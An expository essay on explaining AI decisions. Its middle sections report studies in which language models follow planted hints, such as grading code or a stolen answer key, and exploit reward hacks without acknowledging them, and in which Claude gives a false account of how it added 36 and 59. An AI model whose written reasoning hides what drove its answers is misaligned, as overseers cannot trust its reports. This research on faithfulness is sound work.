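Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's actual reasoning.

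They therefore want to keep people's opinions out of tests of faithfulness, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations improve people's decisions. In their imaginary example, a program explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the program relied on.

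Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will probably find one. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. An explanation of the bank's network might be faithful for applicants with ordinary incomes but not for very rich ones.

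### Planting a reason

Nobody has a list of a language model's true reasons to compare with its written ones, so researchers plant a reason themselves. Suppose the bank has a language model decide on loans, and someone adds a note to an applicant's file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model approves the loan without the note and refuses it with the note, the note made the difference. Reasoning that mentions only the missed payments has left out a cause. Over many cases, researchers calculate:

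faithfulness rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

If the note turns 40 approvals into refusals and the model's reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Even when the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they argued for that answer in detail.

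In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In one, the user said they thought the answer was A but were curious to hear the model's view. Another was a fragment of grading code that accepted only A, and a third told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

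*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises results on how often models acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not a sign of openness. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

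### Newer measurements

Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six different hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. One hint only rearranged the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis. With the other five, models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases.

A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Young also scored the same cases by a second method, which accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other language models.

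| Hint | Content | Rate by single judge | Rate by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
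| Unauthorised access | This answer comes from a break-in to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most on cases that include the professor's opinion. A text may mention that opinion but argue for the answer on other grounds. A keyword search counts this as faithful, but a judge that checks whether the argument depended on the opinion may not. In the companion paper *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture.

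DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate also varies between studies. It was 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. These rates are therefore more useful for comparing models under one judge than for estimating how much any model leaves out.

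Anthropic had meanwhile reported that its newer models seldom used such hints any more, which would make the test uninformative. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), a post from the research organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. All thirty models in its tests, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, still sometimes followed hints to wrong answers, though newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed. However, for these and several other recent models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hint.

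The Redwood researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1 either. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, they came close to the original faithfulness rate, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts much more faithful. They also found that all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after they removed questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint. A correct hint may be easier to leave out because a model can often produce a sound argument for a correct answer.

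An applicant would probably see only the model's final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning does. When Young searched the two separately for keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint on average, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the models only had to select an option, so a short answer may omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning. Access to the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because in a related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint in 11.8% of cases.

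### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They consider reasoning faithful only if it is sound, discloses the relevant causes and affects the answer. If someone replaces a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.

A model's explanation can leave out parts of its calculation as well as hints it used. In one reported example, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, later writes 13 without comment, and gets the right perimeter. The written steps lead to a different answer, so the model must have done part of the work without writing it down.

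Barez and colleagues suspect that the networks' design is partly responsible. A network can pursue several routes to an answer at once, but a text has to present one step after another. For example, a model might recall the square root of 144 and calculate it at the same time. If researchers delete the written step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12, and Barez and colleagues conclude that it was not relying on that step. But they also report that when something blocks one route, another can take over. The model may have used the step when it was there and recalled the answer when it was not, so deleting a step can show only that the model did not need it.

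Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since any narrative of a network's computation has to leave something out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models omit the hint because statements in a chain of thought usually help solve the problem, and mentioning the hint may not. On this view, the hint often nudges the reasoning along the way, rather than fixing an answer in advance that the chain of thought then justifies.

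The distinction is sound, but incomplete reasoning can still mislead people. Suppose the bank's language model refused the loan partly because of the missed payments and partly because of the manager's note. A letter that mentions only the missed payments is true but incomplete. An applicant who then clears their record will expect to get the loan, but the model may refuse them again if the note is still in the file.

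### Reasoning that a task requires

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) defends a more limited use of chains of thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can take in the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it is unsurprising that models often don't mention the hint. If a clue takes several steps to work out, though, the model has to write the steps down, where a reader can see them.

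To test this, METR's researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email gives the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. They attached the clues to mathematics problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, the researchers found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the others.

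This is strong evidence that written reasoning is informative when a model needs it. However, METR used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. METR's standard is also lenient. In one example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model attributes the multiplication to a dream before working through the sum to 23. METR counts this reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense because it includes every major step. It shows how the model got from the numbers to 23, but it is wrong about where the numbers came from. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were complex.

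The finding offers little reassurance to the loan applicant. A language model can probably read "two missed payments" or "the manager expects a refusal" and refuse the loan without writing any intermediate steps, so the decision is more like METR's cases with easy clues than those with hard ones. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that even when a model needs its chain of thought, it may also use reasoning it does not write down.

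A chain of thought differs from an explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" rather than a way to communicate information. Similarly, a person's rough working may help them reach an answer without being meant to explain how they did it.

### Tracing a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the process in the network itself, by working out what its parts do and how they combine. They call a group of connected parts that does a particular job a circuit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method works roughly as follows:

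1. A single neuron often has several unrelated jobs, so the researchers train a replacement for the neurons. It consists of 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept.
2. They label a feature by reading examples of text that activate it.
3. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. They draw the result as a network of nodes and arrows, called an attribution graph. It includes error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those.
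4. They remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or activate some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. In one example, Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin", although the model also uses a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

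### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it gets there by two routes at once:

- Approximate size. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- Last digit. Features for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activate a feature for sums that end in 5.

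The model then combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The second route works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and neither route carries a 1 from the ones to the tens.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of feature as before, so the model had not switched to the method it described. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to calculate and to explain by different processes. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people presumably describe the method they learned at school.

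They had further evidence that the last-digit feature affects Claude's answers. The same feature is active when Claude predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the volume appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

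Claude's reply meets Doran, Schulz and Besold's definition of a comprehensible system because its words let a reader connect 36 and 59 with 95 and check the arithmetic. The attribution graph partly meets the definition of an interpretable system because it lets specialists see how the model maps the input to the output without relying on the reply. The two accounts contradict each other about how the model reached 95, so a reader can follow the arithmetic in the reply without learning anything true about the mechanism. The reply still justifies the answer well, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that the sum is right.

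Barez and colleagues cite this case as evidence against chains of thought, but it is weak evidence for that. Claude answered in a single word and described a method only afterwards, when the researchers asked for one. If it had written out the column addition before answering, the written 15 and the carried 1 might have helped produce the answer. The example shows that a model's later account of itself can be wrong, which is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

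### Is a traced circuit an explanation?

Erasmus and colleagues apply the new mechanist account of explanation to neural networks. The addition circuit fits this account because researchers can identify its parts, describe what each one contributes, and test predictions by changing a part.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* examines tools that describe a network's internal activity in words. Developers train these tools so that another network can reconstruct the activity from the description, but a description can make this possible without explaining the activity. The paper compares this with chains of thought, which people came to trust because models that wrote out their steps got more answers right. In both cases, people treat words that accompany a process as a report on it, although developers never tested for this in training.

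Miller would want an explanation to do more than describe a model's parts correctly. A specialist might understand from a graph of the addition circuit why the answer ends in 5, but most people would need someone to put the graph into words.

The circuit also covers very little of the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so their graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes circuit tracing as able to distinguish real computation from rationalisation, but labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

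For some narrow tasks, researchers can be more thorough. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) examines adding two five-digit numbers. There are ten billion possible sums, too many to test, but people understand addition well enough to list every kind of difficult case. The rarest is a sum like 55555 + 44445, in which a 1 carries through all the digits. Nobody has a comparable list for loan applications or most other tasks people give a language model.

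Findings about how one model adds may not hold for another. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. This need not conflict with the findings about Claude, since two descriptions of a network can both be correct.

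Interpretability tools, which look inside a model, don't always explain its behaviour better than what it wrote. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour with counterfactual experiments, which change the supposed cause and check whether the behaviour changes. The tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone, and the result was the same when Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote out its reasoning.

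A circuit is also hard to read. Lindsey and colleagues warn that learning to use their interface well takes some time, and most readers will see only simplified diagrams in which the researchers have chosen the groups and labels. These readers can easily follow a diagram that leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", but they cannot check that the labels fit the features. For them, the diagram works like the symbols of a comprehensible system. The model is partly interpretable, but only to people who can examine the features and run the interventions.

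Doran, Schulz and Besold's remark that deep neural networks are unlikely to be interpretable "by most users" therefore still holds, but specialists can now trace some of a commercial language model's computations and test what they find. Even so, Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. If the bank's language model refused an applicant, its engineers might be able to trace part of the reason, but the applicant would have to trust their explanation.

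## What must be specified to say what an explanation achieves?

A bank could claim to have explained a refusal because its engineers traced part of a network's calculation, because a language model described its own reasoning, or because a clerk sent a letter about missed payments. These are different achievements, and nobody can tell which one the bank has managed until it answers six questions:

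1. What does the explanation explain: the training, the model, one decision or a pattern in the world?
2. Which question does it answer, and against what alternative?
3. Where does its content come from: the mechanism, an approximation or the model's own statement?
4. How did anyone check that it is true?
5. Whom is it for?
6. What can that person do afterwards?

Besold and Uckelman list requirements for a good explanation, such as sufficient accuracy. These questions need answers before anyone applies those requirements, because nobody can judge whether an explanation is accurate enough without knowing what it is supposed to describe.

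### Subject and question

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin distinguishes an explanation of how a model works from an explanation of how the world works. A bank that uses a neural network to refuse a loan might tell the applicant that people with missed payments are more likely to default on a new loan. That may be true of borrowers even if the network ignored missed payments. An applicant who took it as the reason for the refusal would then look for mistakes in the wrong part of their record.

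It is just as easy to confuse an explanation of training with an explanation of a single decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* takes two terms from Anders Søgaard. A network has training opacity if experts cannot say how the training data led to its parameters, and inference opacity if they cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input. Even the order of the training examples can affect the result. If the bank shuffled its records and trained the network again, the new network might approve an applicant whom the old one refused. Even with a perfect account of the old network's calculation, the applicant would not learn that the refusal had depended on the order of the records.

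A true answer can also mislead if the bank and the applicant have different alternatives in mind. Suppose the applicant asked for 20 thousand but would gladly have taken 5 thousand, and wants to know why the bank rejected them instead of offering less. The bank replies that it would have approved the loan if they had missed no payments. The applicant concludes that the bank considered them too risky even for a small loan. But the bank's formula has no input for loan size, so the bank never considered a smaller loan, and a lender that does might well approve one.

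People in different positions tend to ask different questions. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, report Zednik's view that a model's creators typically ask how it processes its inputs, while someone affected by a decision is more likely to ask why.

### Source and check

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) points out that explanation methods can produce very different explanations from the same data. One method might rank missed payments as the main reason for a bank's refusal, and another might rank income first. If the bank prints only "main reason: missed payments", the applicant cannot know that the reason depended on the choice of method. The bank could also choose the method whose reasons led to the fewest complaints.

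An explanation need not always come from the mechanism. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. For example, the bank might describe its network as trying to avoid defaults and treating two missed payments as a warning of one. If nobody can compare this description with the mechanism, its value depends on how well it tracks the network's decisions, which somebody has to measure.

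A high overall agreement rate can also hide frequent disagreement on the decisions being explained. Suppose the bank bases its letters on a simple model that agrees with the network for 95% of applicants. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the two models disagree on 50, and the network refuses 100. If all 50 disagreements are among those refusals, the simple model would have approved half the people whose refusals it is supposed to explain, so the agreement rate that matters to refused applicants is 50%.

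### Reader and use

Sokol and Flach (2021) hold in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that whether something explains a system depends on the context and on what the recipient already knows. They borrow a distinction between functional understanding, which is enough to use a thing, and structural understanding, which covers how and why it works. Someone who knows that a switch turns on a lamp has functional understanding, while an electrician who knows about circuits has structural understanding and can apply it to other devices. The bank might test a one-line letter on applicants, find that they know what to do next, and tell a regulator that its system is explainable. A regulator who did not ask whom the letter was for might assume that somebody at the bank understands the network.

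Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter ask in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) whether the explanations researchers produce are useful to the people affected by decisions. A letter could do well on the other five questions and still be of no use to the applicant. Suppose it reads, "we based our decision on your income, your missed payments and your years in the job". This is true, anyone can check it against the formula, and most applicants will understand it. But the bank could send the same letter to everyone it refuses, and the letter does not help any of them decide whether to complain, wait or look for a better-paid job. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Edwards and Veale's warning that a legal right to explanation could be an illusion. Institutions might get away with poor automated decisions as long as they supplied some explanation, even if nobody could use it to challenge the result.

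### Four answers to the refused applicant

Suppose the bank uses its four-parameter formula and is choosing between four ways of answering the applicant.

| | The full formula | "Payment history" | "With no missed payments you would have been approved" | "Our policy protects borrowers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it explain? | The model, and through it every decision | One decision | One decision | The bank's policy |
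| Which question, against what alternative? | How does the model score people? No alternative | Why was I refused? Alternative unstated | Why was I refused rather than approved? | What is good about refusing people like me? |
| Where does the content come from? | The mechanism | Unstated; perhaps the formula, perhaps a fixed phrase | The formula, run on a changed record | The bank's staff |
| How can someone check it? | Recalculate past scores and compare them with the decisions | Only after the bank says what the phrase means | Run the formula with no missed payments; the score is 0.4 | Study what happens to borrowers |
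| Whom is it for? | Auditors and statisticians | Applicants who know their own record | Most applicants | Applicants, regulators and the public |
| What can they do afterwards? | Predict any decision and look for unfair weights | Look for mistakes in the record | Dispute the missed payments, or see what a clean record is worth | Dispute the policy, but not its application to them |

An auditor should ask for the formula, because it is the only one of the four answers that covers other applicants. The statement about missed payments is the most useful to the applicant and is easy to check, but it leaves out that an income of 64 thousand would also have been enough. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) warn in *Transparency as design publicity* that such counterfactual explanations simplify black boxes and may mislead the public about a model's normative features. The applicant might wrongly conclude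 that the bank rejects everyone with two missed payments.

Loi and colleagues prefer that institutions explain an algorithm as something people designed for a goal, and report how well it achieves that goal. By this standard, "our policy protects borrowers" is incomplete because it names a goal but gives no measure of success. The bank's lending formula also gives a reason to doubt the claim, since the bank lends to anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, including people it considers almost as likely to default as to repay.

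The policy answer is also only a justification in Miller's sense. Babic and colleagues argue that effective explanations should give motivating reasons, the ones that actually move someone to act. The policy answer may not give the bank's actual reason, since the bank could send the same answer to someone it had refused because of a typing error.

### What different people want

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish five classes of stakeholder who call for explanations: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. At the bank, these would be the loan officers, the engineers, the applicants, the bank itself and the authority that supervises it. One person can belong to several classes. Langer and colleagues also compiled 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications. These are things stakeholders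 want from AI systems that explanations might help to provide. For instance, developers want to find bugs, and regulators want to know who is accountable.

In their model, an explanation method produces information, the information improves somebody's understanding, and that understanding affects whether these desiderata are met. The context influences the last two steps. If the desiderata are still not met, the bank can change the method.

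This helps locate failures. Suppose loan officers keep accepting the system's bad recommendations after the bank starts showing them explanations. The information may be poor, or the officers may have misunderstood it. They may also understand it fully but lack the time to act on it, in which case a better explanation will not help.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum such as fairness. It is satisfied substantially if the system is fair, and epistemically if people can find out whether it is fair. An auditor who discovers that the bank's model discriminates has made only epistemic progress.

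Langer and colleagues' own list shows that the evidence for the links is thin. Of the 78 works they cite for the claim that explanations help people place the right amount of trust in a system, 67 did not test it, two found evidence for it, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. None of the 35 works they cite for legal compliance tested that claim. Where a publication did not name the stakeholders, Langer and colleagues assigned them by what they call "mostly common-sense" judgment. The list also mixes means with ends, since it includes transparency, which people usually want for the sake of something else. Although the list is offered only as a set of examples, it oddly omits contesting a decision and getting a better one next time, which may be the two things a refused applicant wants most.

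### Understanding as a set of abilities

Two of the same researchers, Speith and Langer, later worked on what "understanding" should mean in such a model. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe it by what a person can do. They group the abilities into six clusters, which they illustrate with a system that ranks job applicants. Applied to the loan, the clusters are:

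- Recognising what a piece of information refers to. The applicant realises that 0.23 is the estimated probability of repayment rather than of default.
- Assessing whether an output or another aspect of the system is adequate. The applicant notices that the bank has counted a payment they made on time.
- Predicting what the system will do. The applicant works out that an income of 50 thousand would still lead to a refusal, because the score would be −0.7.
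- Intervening to reach a goal. The applicant starts from approval and works back to an income of 64 thousand. An engineer might instead change the model.
- Explaining an output by its causes, or the system by its parts and how they interact.
- Designing a system that meets given requirements, by specifying its parts and how they fit together. Training a neural network does not count, because the engineer does not specify how it works.

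Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, intervening and explaining side by side above it, and designing at the top. They do not want every explanation to aim for the top. In their example, an applicant who suspects discrimination must be able to assess how her protected characteristics affected her rejection. An auditor must assess the system's statistics and also predict that it will stay fair. If the system is unfair, a developer must be able to intervene.

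This account's main advantage is that researchers can test it. In studies of LIME, participants chose between equally accurate models that relied on different strategies, looked for the source of a model's failures, and improved a model after seeing explanations. In another study, people had to find which values in a decision tree would need to change to alter its classification. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tested designing.

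Speith and colleagues do not specify how good a person has to be. Someone can predict a system if they can "reliably" anticipate "(roughly)" what it will do, but this could mean being right about nine decisions out of ten or only six. The order of the clusters also does not determine who understands more, because they accept that a person may have an ability near the top without those below it. For example, an engineer might be able to explain a medical program's output without knowing enough medicine to assess it.

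Speith and colleagues also consider someone who recites an explanation without understanding it. They reply that reciting does not count as explaining, and that researchers can detect it by asking people to rephrase the explanation or make predictions about altered cases. This is sound practical advice, but it is somewhat circular as a definition, because it rules out reciting on the grounds that the person does not understand, when the abilities were supposed to define understanding. The circularity does limited damage to their project, since they say they are not trying to establish what understanding ultimately is.

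Testing people's abilities cannot replace checking whether an explanation is true, because a false explanation can also improve their performance, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted words. Speith and colleagues see a related danger when an explanation's supplier and recipient have conflicting interests, because the supplier may benefit from giving the recipient a false sense of understanding.

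### A telephone contract for €10 a month

A recent European case tests these distinctions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the courts call CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient.

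When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. She had good reason to check it because, according to the Vienna court, the information she had been sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

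The Vienna court referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) that a person in CK's position has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining. The court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used that data.

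The Court of Justice rejects both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", such as an algorithm, and a detailed description of every step as explanations, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. It suggests that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in the applicant's data would have led to a different result.

The judges base these conclusions on the explanation's main purpose, which is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. Gyevnar and colleagues had taken a similar view two years earlier, when scholars still disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to explanation at all. They argued that transparency in law is a means to other ends, while explainable AI researchers tend to treat it as an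 end in itself.

The ruling gives good guidance on most of the six questions. The explanation concerns a decision about a particular person, and it must describe what the company actually did and enable that person to contest the result. The ruling gives the least guidance on how the recipient can check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the decision was based on what she was told. The Court of Justice requires the company to explain what it actually applied, including why the result differed from the one it had sent her, but gives her no general way to verify that explanation herself. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see, so a judge might be able to check a formula that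 CK never sees.

Suppose the bank decided on loans without human involvement. Of its four answers, "Our policy protects borrowers" would almost certainly fail, because it does not describe how the bank used the applicant's data. "Payment history" identifies some of the data but gives little indication of how the bank used them. The four-parameter formula is a harder case, since the judges object to complex formulas and this one is short. But the professionals at JPMorgan Chase had trouble with formulas of this kind, so the bank would be unwise to send it without an explanation. The statement about missed payments comes closest to what the judges suggest, though the bank should add that it also used the applicant's income and years in the job.

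### Should we name the purpose and drop the word?

If the purpose settles so much, it may be better to talk only about purposes. Maya Krishnan argues for something close to this in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable.
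2. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination.
3. There are often other ways to achieve those ends.
4. Anyone who describes the problem as a lack of interpretability has therefore mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and may overlook better ones.

She concludes that, where possible, people should frame the discussion in terms of the ends. Suppose a regulator worries that the bank's network discriminates. If the regulator demands an interpretable network, the bank may spend a year on explanation methods when it could have started looking for discrimination by counting refusals.

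*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes her comparison between describing a network's causal process and answering "why did you give that answer?" by describing how one's neurons are firing. The description may be correct, but it does not justify the answer. The summary also quotes her as saying that she does not make "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", so "drop the word" overstates her position.

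Beisbart and Räz consider Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself or, like money, useful for many purposes. People who want money only for what it buys still have reason to think about it. The comparison is less convincing if Krishnan is right that the word "interpretability" is vague, because everyone agrees on what counts as a euro. Erasmus and colleagues make the more limited point that we shouldn't give up defining interpretability just because other solutions exist.

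Krishnan recommends restating the demand for explanation in terms of its purpose. Speith and colleagues have the best reply. Different purposes often require the same ability, so it is worth studying the abilities separately. Some purposes also require understanding. Nobody can oversee a system without understanding something about it, and people may need an explanation to find out that a fair system is fair. CK's case supports this reply. She wanted to contest a score, and the Court of Justice held that people cannot fully exercise the right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Her demand therefore still requires understanding when it is restated in terms of its purpose.

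The reply defends understanding more than the word "interpretability". Speith and colleagues concede in a footnote that their position may be closer to Krishnan's than it seems, because they too ask what each purpose requires. The bank can often follow Krishnan's advice and check for discrimination across thousands of loans by counting refusals, but it has to explain something when one person complains. The Court of Justice used CK's right to contest the decision to work out what had to be explained, without asking whether the company's model was interpretable.
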